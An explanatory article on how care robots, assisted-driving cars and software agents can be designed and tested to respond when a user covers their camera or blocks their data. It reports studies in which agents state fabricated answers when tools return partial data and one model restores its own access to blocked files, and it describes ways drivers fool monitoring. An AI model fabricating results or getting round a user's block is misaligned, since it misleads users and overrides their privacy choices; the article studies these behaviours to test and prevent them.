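In a hazard analysis, designers list the ways a machine could hurt someone before they decide how it should behave. They should treat covering a camera as foreseeable misuse and include it in that list, along with wet floors and flat batteries.

Suppose a care robot helps a woman who can walk with support but can't sit down or stand up alone. It gives her its arm on the way to the bathroom, lowers her onto the toilet and later lifts her back up. At some point, someone puts a towel over its camera. The obvious rule is that the robot should stop moving.

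Analysts can test such a rule with system-theoretic process analysis, a common hazard analysis method, by asking how an action could cause harm if it is missing, unwanted, badly timed or the wrong length. If the robot doesn't stop, it may miss the seat as it lowers her. If it stops halfway through a lift, it leaves her hanging in its arms. If it stops suddenly while she is leaning on it, she may fall. If it stays stopped for too long, she can't get off the toilet. The response therefore has to depend on what the robot is doing when the camera goes dark.

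### What the safety standards cover

For cars, the main guide to this kind of analysis is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022). It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the sensors or software aren't good enough for the situation. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

Taping over a cabin camera could be classed as either foreseeable misuse or abuse. A carmaker could write "do not cover the camera" in the manual and then treat every cover as abuse, which would excuse it from analysing something it knows drivers do. The withdrawn earlier version, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), made this easier because it classed any intentional alteration of the system's operation as abuse. A better test is whether the maker could have predicted the behaviour, and the UN rules for assisted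 driving already apply it. A revision of ISO's *Road vehicles* reached the working-draft stage in July 2026 with the same exclusion of abuse. *Modeling and Validating Foreseeable Misuse in Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a study of automatic emergency braking, says the standard lacks concrete guidance on validating misuse scenarios.

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. According to the catalogue of ANSI, the American standards institute, the current third edition covers foreseeable misuse and abuse, as well as physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that the standard is built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use. A robotaxi company's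 safety case would have to address a towel over the lidar. The second edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), added a requirement that occupants can get out safely on demand and without conditions. A car that refuses to drive with a covered camera therefore may not keep its passenger inside until they uncover it.

ISO 13482 is the standard for service robots, and a second edition is due to replace the 2014 edition. The catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics* lists the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval, but Intertek's webinar notice *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026". Anyone buying or building a robot should check which edition applies.

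ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft that went to a vote that year, adds clauses on cybersecurity and data protection. For most hazards, it sets out inherently safe design first, then safeguards, then information for users. For the towel, that would mean building a robot that can wait outside the bathroom, then making it slow down when it can't see, and only then printing a warning in the manual. But the draft excludes medical devices and sets no requirements for transporting people. A robot that lifts and moves a person may fall outside it, so its designers have to do much of the analysis themselves.

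### Choosing the lowest expected loss

The robot knows that its camera is dark but not why, so it should compare how each response would turn out under every likely cause. Let *P*(*c* | *e*) be the probability of cause *c* given the evidence *e*, and let *L*(*r*, *c*) be the loss if the robot chooses response *r* and *c* is the true cause. Among the responses it is allowed to make, the robot chooses the one with the lowest expected loss:

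Σ *P*(*c* | *e*) × *L*(*r*, *c*)

The sum runs over all the causes. Suppose the woman asks the robot to lift her off the toilet while its camera is dark. The robot puts the chance of a towel at 80%, steam on the lens at 15% and a camera fault at 5%. The losses here are invented:

| Response | Loss if towel | Loss if steam | Loss if fault | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift her by touch alone | 10 | 10 | 30 | 11 |
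| Ask her to clear the lens for the lift | 2 | 3 | 12 | 2.65 |
| Call a carer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot should ask her to clear the lens, which only makes her wait needlessly if the camera is broken. Lifting by touch is riskiest in that same case, because whatever broke the camera may also have damaged the touch sensors.

If she wipes the lens, says there is nothing on it and the picture stays dark, the probabilities change to 90% for a fault and 10% for steam. Lifting by touch then has an expected loss of 28, and asking again has an expected loss of 11.1. Calling a carer still has a loss of 6, so it is now the best choice.

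*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) addresses a simpler version of this problem. Its robot vacuum must choose between conflicting rules while its battery runs down, some messes damage it, and a person moves between rooms making more messes.

### Limits that losses can't outweigh

Suppose the bathroom robot could also switch on a second camera without telling the woman. A designer might give that an expected loss of 1, reasoning that the woman would never find out, and this would be lower than the loss for any response in the table. The robot therefore needs limits that rule out some responses before the comparison starts. It must not secretly bypass a cover, tell anyone more than the user has agreed to, or put third parties at more than a fixed level of risk. The last limit must allow some risk, because banning all risk would stop the robot from moving.

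*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso et al., 2026) distinguishes non-negotiable hard constraints, such as safety, from soft values, such as privacy and autonomy, which people may trade against other things. Privacy is mostly a soft value, since the woman may well give up a little of it for a safer lift. But she has no say in that trade if the camera is secret, so the ban on secret cameras should be a hard constraint.

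Strict limits can also leave a machine with no permitted response. Silva Junior and colleagues analysed a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. If the patient narrows their consent while the network is monitoring them outdoors, one rule forbids it to continue and another requires it to, so the software gets stuck. A robot that got stuck while holding someone would be dangerous, so its designers should check that it always has at least one response that breaks no limit, such as lowering the person to where the lift began.

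### Who sets the losses

An engineer can measure how often a lift by touch goes wrong, but not how bad it is to be seen on the toilet. If the woman minds the camera far more than the designers assumed, the 2 in the table should be, say, an 8. The expected loss of asking her to clear the lens is then 7.45, so the robot should call a carer instead.

Suppose the manufacturer pays for the carer's visits and adds 2 to that row to cover the cost. The figure for calling a carer rises to 8, so the robot goes back to asking the woman to uncover the lens. Changing that one number, in a file she will probably never see, means she has to put up with a camera she dislikes so that the company can save the price of a visit.

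Users should therefore set the values for the losses that fall on them. Few people can put a number on embarrassment, but most can answer a question such as "Would you rather wait 20 minutes for a carer, or uncover the lens for one minute?" Regulators should set the ceiling on risk to third parties, because neither the user nor the company bears that risk. The company's own costs don't belong in the table.

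In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) propose that ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users draw up such requirements together. They think the project should end if these groups can't agree or the robot can't meet the requirements, and they count that as a good outcome. Ending the project would be hard for a company that had already built the robot, which is a reason to hold the discussion early.

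### A care robot in the bathroom

No designer can ask a robot to work out its losses from nothing while a woman hangs in its arms. It is safer to do the comparison in advance and store the results in a table. This one assumes that the robot also has a microphone, touch sensors and a lidar near the floor:

| Activity | Who is mainly at risk | First 10 seconds | Until the agreed time is up | After that |
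|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting while she uses the toilet | The user | Says it can't see and asks how long she wants | Stays still and listens for a call or a crash | Asks whether she is all right |
| Walking with her on its arm | The user | Comes to a gentle stop and keeps its arm steady | Helps her to the nearest seat if she asks | Offers to call a carer |
| Lifting or lowering her | The user | Finishes or reverses the movement | Starts no new lift unless she has agreed to lifts by touch | Offers to call a carer |
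| Moving alone near a guest or child | A third party | Slows to 0.2 metres per second | Carries nothing hot or heavy | Parks against a wall |

In the middle of a lift, the robot should move in whichever direction gets the user onto a firm seat sooner. If both directions would take about as long, it should reverse, because it has just travelled that path and found it clear. The last row is stricter because the user can accept a bruise for herself but not for a visiting child.

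A state machine puts these responses in order. It lists the conditions a robot can be in and the events that move it from one to another:

| State | What the robot does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Uses its camera, and slows down as soon as the picture goes dark | The picture stays dark for 2 seconds: go to Securing |
| Securing | Follows the "first 10 seconds" column, and tells her it can't see | She is supported and the robot is still: go to Private |
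| Private | Waits for the time she asked for, or 10 minutes if she didn't say | Time runs out or it hears a crash: go to Checking. The lens stays clear for 3 seconds: go to Restoring |
| Checking | Asks whether she is all right, and asks again more loudly after 3 minutes | She answers: return to Private. She is silent for 2 minutes after the second question, or for 30 seconds after a crash: go to Calling |
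| Calling | Phones her chosen contact, then the next on her list after 1 minute | Someone arrives, or she says she is fine |
| Restoring | Says it can see again, and stays still | She tells it to continue: go to Normal |

As in the graded alert described earlier, the system moves to Calling from any state if it hears a cry for help, but it doesn't summon the emergency services because of silence alone. Clearing the lens doesn't cancel a call, because the person who took the towel down may not be the woman who needed help.

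The two-second delay keeps the robot from making an announcement every time a hand passes the lens. Restoring keeps the robot from suddenly moving its arm again if the towel slips off while she is reaching past it. The new edition of ISO's *Robotics* also has a clause on restart interlocks, which govern when a stopped robot may move again.

Writing down the timings makes the total delay clear. If she covers the lens without saying for how long and then slides quietly to the floor, the robot waits 10 minutes, asks, waits 3 more, asks again and waits another 2. It then calls her contact, about 15 minutes after she covered the lens. If the robot hears her fall, it calls after about 30 seconds. A household that finds 15 minutes too long can shorten the first wait and accept more interruptions.

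The robot must also be able to phone someone while its arms are busy. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home robot designed to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. In a simulation, a person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal, and the robot does not call for help within the four-minute deadline.

### Two requirements in temporal logic

Unlike the state machine, which describes one design, a requirement describes what every acceptable design must do. Temporal logic lets engineers write requirements about time precisely enough for software to check. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "at some point", and numbers in square brackets limit them to a period in seconds. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if ... then".

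Take the requirement that if the camera stays blocked while the robot moves, the robot tells the user within 10 seconds:

□ ( □[0,10] (*blocked* ∧ *moving*) → ◇[0,10] *informed* )

Whenever the camera is blocked and the robot moves throughout the next 10 seconds, the user is informed within those 10 seconds.

The terms need to be defined as carefully as the formula. *Informed* should become true when the robot tells her and stay true until the lens clears. If it were true only while the robot was speaking, the formula would require a new announcement every 10 seconds for as long as the robot kept moving. *Moving* should stay true until the robot has stood still for a minute. Otherwise, a robot that paused for a moment every nine seconds would never have to tell her anything. The requirement also needs a deadline, because if the robot only had to tell her eventually, no recording could show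 that it had failed.

The ban on secret workarounds needs no clock. In words, while the camera is blocked, the robot uses no extra sensor unless the user has permitted it:

□ ( (*blocked* ∧ ¬*permitted*) → ¬*extra sensor* )

A rule for covered sensors can be written as "always, if a user has covered a sensor, no extra sensor is on", where an extra sensor is one that wasn't already running when the cover went on. Choi and colleagues wrote the privacy rule for their video filter in the same form: "always, if a person is in the picture, no face is visible". A single frame that breaks such a rule proves a violation, so software can check the rule while the robot runs.

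### Rules that carers and lawyers can read

Few of the people who should help set these requirements can read the formulas, so Calinescu and colleagues use a rule language closer to English. One of their rules is for a robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The robot must call emergency support within 4 minutes of detecting a person on the floor, but if the person doesn't assent, it must not call during those 4 minutes.

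An automated check found a serious flaw in this seemingly respectful rule. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would never call for help for them. The repaired rule blocks the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't assent, so the robot must be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise a reply.

A second check found that the ban could also stop the robot from calling when a smoke alarm went off soon after a fall. Calinescu and colleagues shortened the ban to 1 minute. That leaves time to report a fire, but after that minute the rule no longer prevents the robot from calling against a conscious person's wishes. It would be better to let the smoke alarm override the ban, which they also propose for the checks the robot makes while it is running.

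Even the repaired rule gives no protection when the camera is covered, because it applies only after the robot has detected someone on the floor. Designers need other rules that take effect when the sensor is lost, as the bathroom timings do.

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a separate program that compares a robot's behaviour with such rules as it works and corrects it when necessary. They wrote nine rules for a humanoid that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. In simulation and on a real robot, the program enforced the rules with negligible delay, and people could add or remove rules easily. A rule for the covered camera might look like this in their notation:

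```
SCOPE Bathroom
IF the camera is covered
  THEN tell the user WITHIN 10 seconds OTHERWISE stop moving
UNLESS the robot is holding the user
  IN WHICH CASE finish or reverse the lift
UNLESS the user calls for help
  IN WHICH CASE phone her contact
```

This rule contains a dangerous mistake. In this language, the last exception that applies replaces everything above it. If the woman calls for help during a lift, the robot has to phone her contact but no longer has to finish the lift. The exception for lifts also cancels the duty to tell her that the camera is covered. Each exception has to repeat the duties that should still apply, which is easy to forget when the rule reads naturally.

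### Turning a user's wishes into rules

A user could also state her own rules aloud. A language model would turn her words into a structured rule, which the robot would store and apply when it plans its movements or uses its sensors.

Methods for specifying some of this behaviour already exist for robot navigation. *NORM-Nav* (2026) separates instructions that hold for a whole task, such as keeping off the grass, from those that a situation triggers, such as slowing down near a car. A language model converts both into the same structured form for the robot's planner. "Never film in the bathroom" would be an instruction of the first kind, and "look away while I'm changing" one of the second. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), a language model writes people's preferences as readable rules and stores them in a memory it can update while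 the robot runs. If someone asks for more space in a supermarket, the robot passes at a greater distance without retraining.

Readable rules let the user catch errors. If she says "don't watch me in the bathroom", the model might write a rule that turns off the main camera but leaves a second camera on, or a rule that protects her but not her guests. The robot should read the rule back to her in plain words before using it.

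Privacy is harder to specify than navigation, partly because a person can see that a robot is standing too close but not that it is still recording. The supermarket robot turns its rules into numerical weights so that it can balance comfort against speed and efficiency. That works for passing distance, but if privacy were only another weight, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it. A limit such as the ban on secret workarounds therefore has to be a fixed rule that the robot cannot trade off against other goals.

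A robot may also have to look at someone to find out whether it should be looking. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) uses the example of a care robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but opens them even then if the user is highly distressed. A robot with a towel over its lens can't see whether the user is undressed. It should assume so, since the user may have covered the lens for that reason.

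A language model cannot safely fill in what the user leaves out, since the models that Sullivan and colleagues tested were poor predictors of people's privacy preferences. A robot could learn from how a household has settled earlier cases, but it should still ask about new ones.

Wishes also change, and *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) sets out how later statements modify earlier ones. If the woman says "don't look in the bathroom" and the next day says "you may look if I fall", the permission becomes an exception to the ban. If she then says "you may look anywhere in the house", the narrower ban on the bathroom still holds. This is a sensible default, since people seldom list every exception when they speak generally. But she may have meant to lift the ban, so the robot should ask.

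### When several people give the rules

Behaviour that suits a user who is alone can embarrass them in front of others. *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!* (Warin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 944 people in Germany and Singapore because smart speakers have little information about who else is in the room and can cross social boundaries when they answer.

The conflict is sharper when one person wants privacy and another needs help. Suppose the woman is washing, with the towel over the lens, when her husband asks the robot to lift him off the toilet. It is fairer to let each adult decide whether the robot may see them and what risks to take with their own body. Letting the account holder decide would be simpler, but it would give an abusive partner control of the camera. If each adult decides, the husband can accept a lift by touch, but he can't order the robot to uncover the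 lens while his wife is undressed. If a lift by touch is too dangerous, the robot can ask her to put on a dressing gown, or it can call a carer.

Legal logic can specify this behaviour. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots as strict rules, which always hold when their conditions are met, and defeasible rules, which yield to conflicting rules of higher rank. The wife's veto over being seen would be strict. Her wish that the robot keep out while she washes would be defeasible, and her husband's need for help would rank above it.

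Ranking rules doesn't settle which value should come first. Silva Junior and colleagues describe a patient at high medical risk who asks for monitoring to stop and doesn't consent to the system alerting anyone. One rule then requires the system to notify a caregiver, and another forbids it. The researchers leave such conflicts to people, who can decide in advance or when the conflict arises, and who record their reasons. For a robot in a private home at night, advance decisions are much more useful because there may be nobody awake to ask.

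### Cases nobody foresaw

Designers will miss something however long they work. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they admit that it is hard to know when a set of rules is complete enough.

A robot could try to work out new rules for itself. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a system that infers safety constraints from what the robot sees, so nobody has to supply them beforehand. This could help in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it depends on sight, which the robot loses when someone covers its camera. Any rules a robot infers should only make it more careful, because a robot that can infer its own permissions could also infer that it may remove a towel covering its camera.

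Designers also have to decide whether the system may do things that users haven't mentioned. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* mostly assumes that people have stated everything they forbid, so anything they haven't forbidden is permitted. That may be adequate for tidying a shelf, but for sensing it is safer to forbid anything users haven't explicitly permitted, because most people won't think to forbid a radio sensor they have never heard of.

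When no rule fits, the robot should keep supporting anyone it is holding, move as little as it can, turn on no extra sensors, and ask. Suppose the woman steps out of the shower and says "pass me the towel", and the only towel in reach is covering the robot's camera. The robot has one rule to fetch what she asks for and another to leave covers alone, and designers probably didn't anticipate this situation. The robot can say that the towel is covering its camera and ask whether she still wants it.

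## How can the behaviour be tested?

To test a machine's rules for a covered camera, someone has to cover the camera and check that the machine follows them. Car testers have the most practice at this. IIHS in the United States and Euro NCAP in Europe have the two most developed schemes, and robot makers could copy parts of both.

### Black foil and cheesecloth

IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) describes two tests of a covered lens. In the first, the tester covers the driver-facing camera completely with black foil while the car is parked, then drives at the speed limit, or at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a test track. After at least 5 seconds at that speed, the tester tries at least three times within 30 seconds to switch on the driving assistance. To pass, the car must either keep the assistance off or begin its warnings within 5 seconds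 after the assistance is switched on.

In the second test, the assistance has been running for at least 5 seconds when the driver puts the foil over the lens with one hand. If the driver can't reach the lens, a passenger covers it. The car must give an alert within 10 seconds.

Two more tests use the same sequence and time limits but hide the driver's face instead of the lens. The driver wears a baseball cap draped with cheesecloth thin enough to see the road through.

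In all four tests, the driver watches the road and keeps both hands on the wheel, except while the view is being blocked. This is good design because any alert must then be a response to the lost view rather than to distraction. The testers run each test three times, restarting the car in between, and IIHS counts only the worst result.

IIHS gives a car credit for tracking the driver's eyes and head only if it passes both lens tests and at least one of the face tests. A car that ignores the foil doesn't get this credit, so it can earn at most a marginal rating for driver monitoring, which adds 15 penalty points. IIHS rates a car acceptable overall if it has between 10 and 29 points, so a car that did everything else perfectly could ignore the foil and still be rated acceptable. Only the Lexus LS's Teammate earned an acceptable rating in March 2024, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says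 First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024).

IIHS tests escalation separately, with the lens uncovered. The driver looks down and holds a phone-sized foam block in both hands, and IIHS rates three measures: a slowdown within 35 seconds, an emergency call and a lockout for the rest of the drive. The car may stop or slow to 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, and the call may go to the manufacturer's service or the local emergency services. The lockout may begin only after the driver has taken control, so that the car is never left with nobody steering.

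A system is rated good for escalation if it has all three measures (the slowdown, the call and the lockout), acceptable if it has two, and marginal if it has one. The testers observe the slowdown themselves but rely on the manufacturer to confirm the other two.

IIHS ends its covered-camera tests at the first alert, so it doesn't check whether a car slows down or calls for help if the driver ignores the warning and leaves the foil on the camera. This case is harder because the camera can no longer show whether the driver has responded. IIHS could test it by leaving the foil on for another minute.

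IIHS hasn't replaced this procedure. Its *Test protocols and technical information* lists the March 2024 version as current, and its *Future test programs and supplemental information*, which includes drafts from June 2026, lists no successor.

### Hats, masks and sunglasses

Euro NCAP pays more attention to things that drivers wear and do every day, which its *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) divides into two groups. The monitoring must keep working in conditions marked "functional". In conditions marked "inform if not functional", it may stop working, but the car must alert the driver.

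| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Any light from bright day to near darkness | Functional |
| Clear or lightly tinted glasses | Functional |
| Face mask | Functional |
| Short or long beard | Functional |
| Sunglasses that let through less than 15% of the light | Inform if not functional |
| Hat or cap | Inform if not functional |
| Fringe over the eyes, or thick eyelash make-up | Inform if not functional |
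| One hand at the top of the steering wheel | Inform if not functional |

The car must notify the driver within 10 seconds of the start of the occlusion, with a visual signal, a sound or both. It may limit the sound to once per journey, but the visual signal must stay on or return every 10 minutes until the monitoring works again.

Euro NCAP's rules leave a gap because they require a car to inform the driver only when the system is inactive or "non-functional", meaning that all of it is unavailable. A system that has lost one part, such as eye tracking, counts as "degraded" instead. If dark sunglasses stop a car from tracking the driver's eyes but not their head, the car can't detect the driver reading a phone by moving only their eyes, and it doesn't have to tell them so.

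Manufacturers submit evidence that their systems meet these requirements, and laboratories check samples of it. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the driver in each warning or intervention test wears a cap, brimless hat, dark sunglasses or face mask, chosen at random, so a manufacturer can't tune its software to a bare-faced driver.

In the blocked-view test, the driver grips the top of the steering wheel for at least 10 seconds, which hides the face from a camera in the instrument cluster. If the camera is elsewhere, such as in the rear-view mirror, the laboratory skips this test unless the manufacturer has declared that another kind of occlusion disables the monitoring. The test therefore addresses a common driving posture more than the use of tape to cover the camera.

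Euro NCAP also tests each car on public roads, where the test driver notes every irrelevant warning, such as a distraction alert while they are looking at the road. If the problem is serious, Euro NCAP can withhold or withdraw the points for that feature. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid the kind of nuisance that led American drivers to unplug their seat-belt interlocks.

### Covering the sensors that face the road

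For cars with assisted driving, Euro NCAP also blocks each outward-facing sensor in turn, before the car starts, while it is moving with the assistance off, and while the assistance is on. For cameras and lidars, the laboratory repeats the tests with half the view covered. Euro NCAP's *Sensor Blocking Method* (2025) specifies a 20-centimetre square of radar-absorbing foam for the front radar and a solid, opaque panel on the windscreen for the camera. When the car is moving, the sensor must go from clear to blocked within two seconds.

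If the cover goes on while the assistance is running, the assistance must end within two minutes. That is much longer than the 10 seconds allowed for a driver-facing camera, and a car at 130 km/h travels more than 4 kilometres in two minutes.

A manufacturer can instead declare that the car performs just as well without the sensor. The laboratory then leaves the cover on and repeats a braking or steering test at the highest speed the car managed with a clear view. A robot maker who says touch alone is good enough for lifting people should have to prove it the same way, with a towel over the camera.

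### What the car tests miss

IIHS covers the lens of the driver-facing camera completely, and Euro NCAP uses half-covers only on sensors that face the road. Neither scheme tests a driver-facing camera partly covered with tape, although a driver might well cover it that way.

To test one way of fooling the car, the IIHS tester straps an ankle weight of up to 5 pounds to the steering wheel to mimic a hand, then holds the foam block in both hands. If the weight switches the assistance off, the tester moves it or makes it lighter and tries again, as a determined driver would. Neither scheme has a similar test for the camera, such as showing it a photograph of an attentive face.

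The tests also use trained drivers for a short time, so they can't detect habits like those of the Tesla drivers who took a month to learn how long they could ignore reminders. They don't vary the driver's motive either. That is reasonable when the car can't detect it, but someone else should then study how the response affects a driver who only wanted to change a shirt. Nobody checks what the system reveals about a passenger, or to whom.

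### What three clean trials prove

If a car fails a test at random with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A car that fails half the time has a one in eight chance of passing three trials in a row, so three clean trials don't rule out a failure rate that high. Testers can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, *p*, by finding the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. For three trials, (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.63, so three clean trials show with 95% confidence only that the car fails less than about 63% of the time.

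| Clean trials in a row | Failure rate they rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% or more |
| 5 | 50% or more |
| 29 | 10% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

If the system fails once, testers need more trials, 473 in total, to show that its failure rate is below 1%.

Counting the worst of three results helps catch cars that fail often. But a car that fails one time in ten still has a 73% chance of passing all three trials.

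This calculation may be too pessimistic about the exact condition tested, since software often responds to the same foil in the same way every time. But even 299 passes with black foil on a sunny day show nothing about white paper at night. IIHS tests only in daylight and dry weather, on straight roads, so that results are comparable. A maker who wants to know how a machine behaves in use has to vary the conditions, which soon takes more trials than anyone can run by hand.

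### Blinding a robot arm

Simulation makes those numbers practical. Testers use fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and recording what happens. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) used this method on π0.5 and GR00T, two AI models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. One camera showed the whole scene and another sat on the robot's wrist. The researchers either turned one camera's image black or froze it on an old frame.

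With clear images, both models nearly always completed their tasks. With the wrist image black from the start, π0.5 succeeded 21% of the time in one set of tasks. It never succeeded with the image frozen. The frozen image was also far more dangerous. The robot knocked other objects out of place in 43% of the trials, compared with 5% with the black image. In 36% of the trials it pressed on something with sustained high force, which never happened with the black image. A frozen image looks normal, so the model keeps acting on it while the real arm moves somewhere else.

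The timing mattered too. When the wrist image went black only after the gripper had closed, π0.5's success rate was 77%. The robot could then drop what it was holding, which happened in 4% of trials if it could sense the position of its own arm and in 29% if it couldn't. A tester who covered the camera only at the start would miss this failure.

Suh and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty image with an average of normal ones. When the scene camera was black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 23% to 65%, but the share of trials in which it disturbed other objects also rose, from 7% to 13%. Counting only finished tasks would miss that increase, so testers of robots that work near people also need to count contact, force and drops.

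The researchers repeated some of the tests on a real arm, with ten trials per condition. The arm completed nine of the ten trials with the scene camera black, but bumped into something else in two of those nine. Faults in the wrist camera were again the worst, with no successes. However, frozen images didn't consistently push the real arm's joints towards their limits as they had in simulation. The arm succeeded in all ten trials with clear images, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

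These robots had no separate program to detect the black image and stop, so the results measure how badly a robot does when it carries on as before. A robot that follows the rules for a covered camera should do much better, and the same tests would show whether it does.

### Agents that fill in the gaps

Testers can make a file unreadable to a software agent or give it only half of a database. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four language models on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, the agents gave the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 6% to 26%.

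The type of failure strongly affected how agents responded. When the computer denied permission to read something, agents reported the problem or gave no answer in 78% of runs and made something up in 15%. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error, they made something up in 38%. One agent added up half the rows in a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

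An instruction never to invent values lowered the overall rate of fabrication from 17% to 14%, but it didn't reduce fabrication when the data were partial, because the agent hadn't noticed that anything was missing. Similarly, the five agent set-ups in *AgentCheck* (2026) passed about nine in ten tests in which a tool failed outright, but fewer than half of those in which the data were bad. None of the four models in the larger study is among the strongest now available, so newer agents may do better. Still, these results suggest that a user who hides part of a screen should cover it with an obvious block, and that testers should try partial covers as well as complete ones.

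Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 10% to 82% because it could restore its own access to blocked files. The smallest model hardly improved. The experiment treated the blocked files as faults, so restoring access counted as a success. If a user had locked the files for privacy, the same action would be a secret workaround, and a test that scored only the answer would reward it.

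### A test plan for machines people may blind

A maker could start in simulation and blind each sensor at every stage of every task. Suppose the bathroom robot has four activities, and testers blind it at the beginning, middle and end of each, using five methods: a black cover, a white cover, a half cover, a frozen image and a photograph held in front of the lens. That makes 60 conditions. Running each 299 times takes 17,940 runs. If a run lasts a minute, that would take 299 hours on one computer or about 15 hours on twenty.

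Recent robot benchmarks offer rules for designing these tests. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) introduces one fault at a time, at three levels of severity, and keeps the task and starting conditions the same, so testers can trace any change to that fault. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reaches 3,296 cases by varying what the cameras lose and when. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) checks that each of its conditions has a solution. Testers of a blinded robot would likewise need to check that at least one permitted response would pass, because otherwise the test only shows that the rules conflict.

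Software can check every recording against the written requirements, such as telling the user within 10 seconds. The recording should mark when the fault began, as the tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) does for software agents. It should also show what information was available to the machine. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two agents can meet the same fault and reach the same result although only one of them later saw the correct data. That agent ignored the correction, which is a different problem from never receiving it. After the simulations, the maker should repeat the riskiest cases on a real robot with a weighted dummy in its arms.

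#### People who try to beat it

The maker should then pay people to spend days trying to defeat the machine. Some would try to make it run at full speed with its camera covered, using photographs, half-covers and covers that come off just before each time limit. Others would play a controlling partner who has the account password and wants to stop someone from calling for help, or to set off so many false alerts that the neighbour stops coming. The testers should include staff from a domestic abuse charity, who would think of attacks that engineers would miss.

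#### Looking for what was hidden

Testers can check whether a machine gets round a cover by planting something that it could learn only by doing so. They might put a card with a random number behind the cover, or a made-up phrase in a locked file, and search the machine's answers, logs and network traffic for the number or phrase. They should also record which sensors had power, because the machine may look at the card without mentioning it.

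A second method compares pairs of runs that are identical except for what is hidden. For example, the card behind the towel could be red in one run and blue in the other. If the robot consistently behaves differently, information is getting past the cover. The difference must be one that only the covered camera could detect. A person moving behind the towel would not be a valid test, because the robot could legitimately hear them.

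#### Asking people what still works

After someone covers the camera, a researcher can ask, "If you fell now, would the robot notice?" and check whether the answer is correct. Testers should count separately the people who wrongly believe that fall detection still works and those who wrongly believe it has stopped. They should include people with poor sight, hearing or memory, and carers who arrive after the camera was covered. They should also ask again after a month, when people have stopped reading the messages. If all 30 people in a study answer correctly, up to 9.5% of similar users may still get it wrong.

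#### Counting after release

Some failures are too rare to show up in laboratory tests. If 1,000 robots run for 30 days without a serious incident, the rate is probably below one per 10,000 robot-days, but a rate just under that would still mean about one incident every ten days across the 1,000 robots. The maker should keep counting false alerts, missed covers and complaints, and should decide beforehand at what numbers it would change the design. The robot can do the counting and send only monthly totals, so that the maker doesn't learn the owner's habits from the time of each cover.

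Bypasses are harder to count because a robot can't report one it hasn't detected. The maker can inspect machines that come in for repair, look for defeat devices on sale online, and survey owners anonymously, much as German accident insurers asked safety specialists about machine guards.

Each software update can change how the machine responds to a covered sensor, so the maker has to rerun the simulations before releasing the update. The 299 clean trials apply only to the version that passed them.
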